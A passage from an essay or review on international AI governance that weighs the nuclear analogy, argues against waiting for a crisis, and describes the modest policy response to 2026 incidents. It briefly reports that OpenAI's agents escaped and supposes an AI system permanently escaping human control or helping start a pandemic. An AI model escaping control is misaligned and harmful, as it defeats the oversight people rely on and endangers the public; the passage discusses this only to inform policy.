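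This is a good argument for studying nuclear history, but a weaker one for copying nuclear institutions. A comparison can suggest questions to ask about AI, but it doesn't show that the answers will be the same. Hatz's selection also somewhat favours the analogy. The review includes works that draw lessons from nuclear history and leaves out those that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. This rule probably excludes some of the analogy's critics.

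People in politics often use the nuclear analogy less carefully. Calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI draw on the part of nuclear history in which one country won a race. In a later part, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which seemed to preserve the US lead. The lesson a government takes from nuclear history therefore depends heavily on which part it has in mind.

### Is it safe to wait for a crisis?

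Relying on a disaster to produce an agreement would be risky. After each of the three crises Wilkinson and colleagues studied, governments could still repair the damage and write new rules. They might not get that chance if an AI system permanently escaped human control or helped someone start a much worse pandemic.

A smaller disaster could also make agreement harder. If a Chinese model helped criminals shut down American hospitals, Washington might respond with sanctions instead of negotiations, much as governments blamed one another over COVID-19. Even a crisis that hurt everybody could lead to hurried rules. After the 2008 financial crisis, institutions dominated by rich countries wrote most of the new regulations, and poorer countries that had also suffered had little say.

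Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments draft agreements now, settle which risks would trigger them, and give the AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. Their precedent is the Montreal Protocol's amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, gases that had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The United States had a full draft ready years before governments adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016.

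The incidents of 2026 were at most a small crisis. After OpenAI's agents escaped, nobody could dismiss the danger as purely theoretical, and cybersecurity is a field with trusted experts. But the known harm was limited, and the United States and China didn't suffer equally. Governments also didn't agree on what the incidents meant. Washington and Beijing each dismissed the public alarm at first as a ploy to help the other.

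The response was correspondingly modest. American AI companies signed a voluntary accord, and the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, though their presidents had planned talks on AI before OpenAI's disclosure. WannaCry is the closest of the three precedents because it was a limited shock that led to few new international rules.

If a much larger accident happened in early 2027, governments would have some of the preparation that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. They have safety institutes, two international scientific assessments and an unfinished channel between the United States and China. But they have no known joint draft of a limit on frontier AI.
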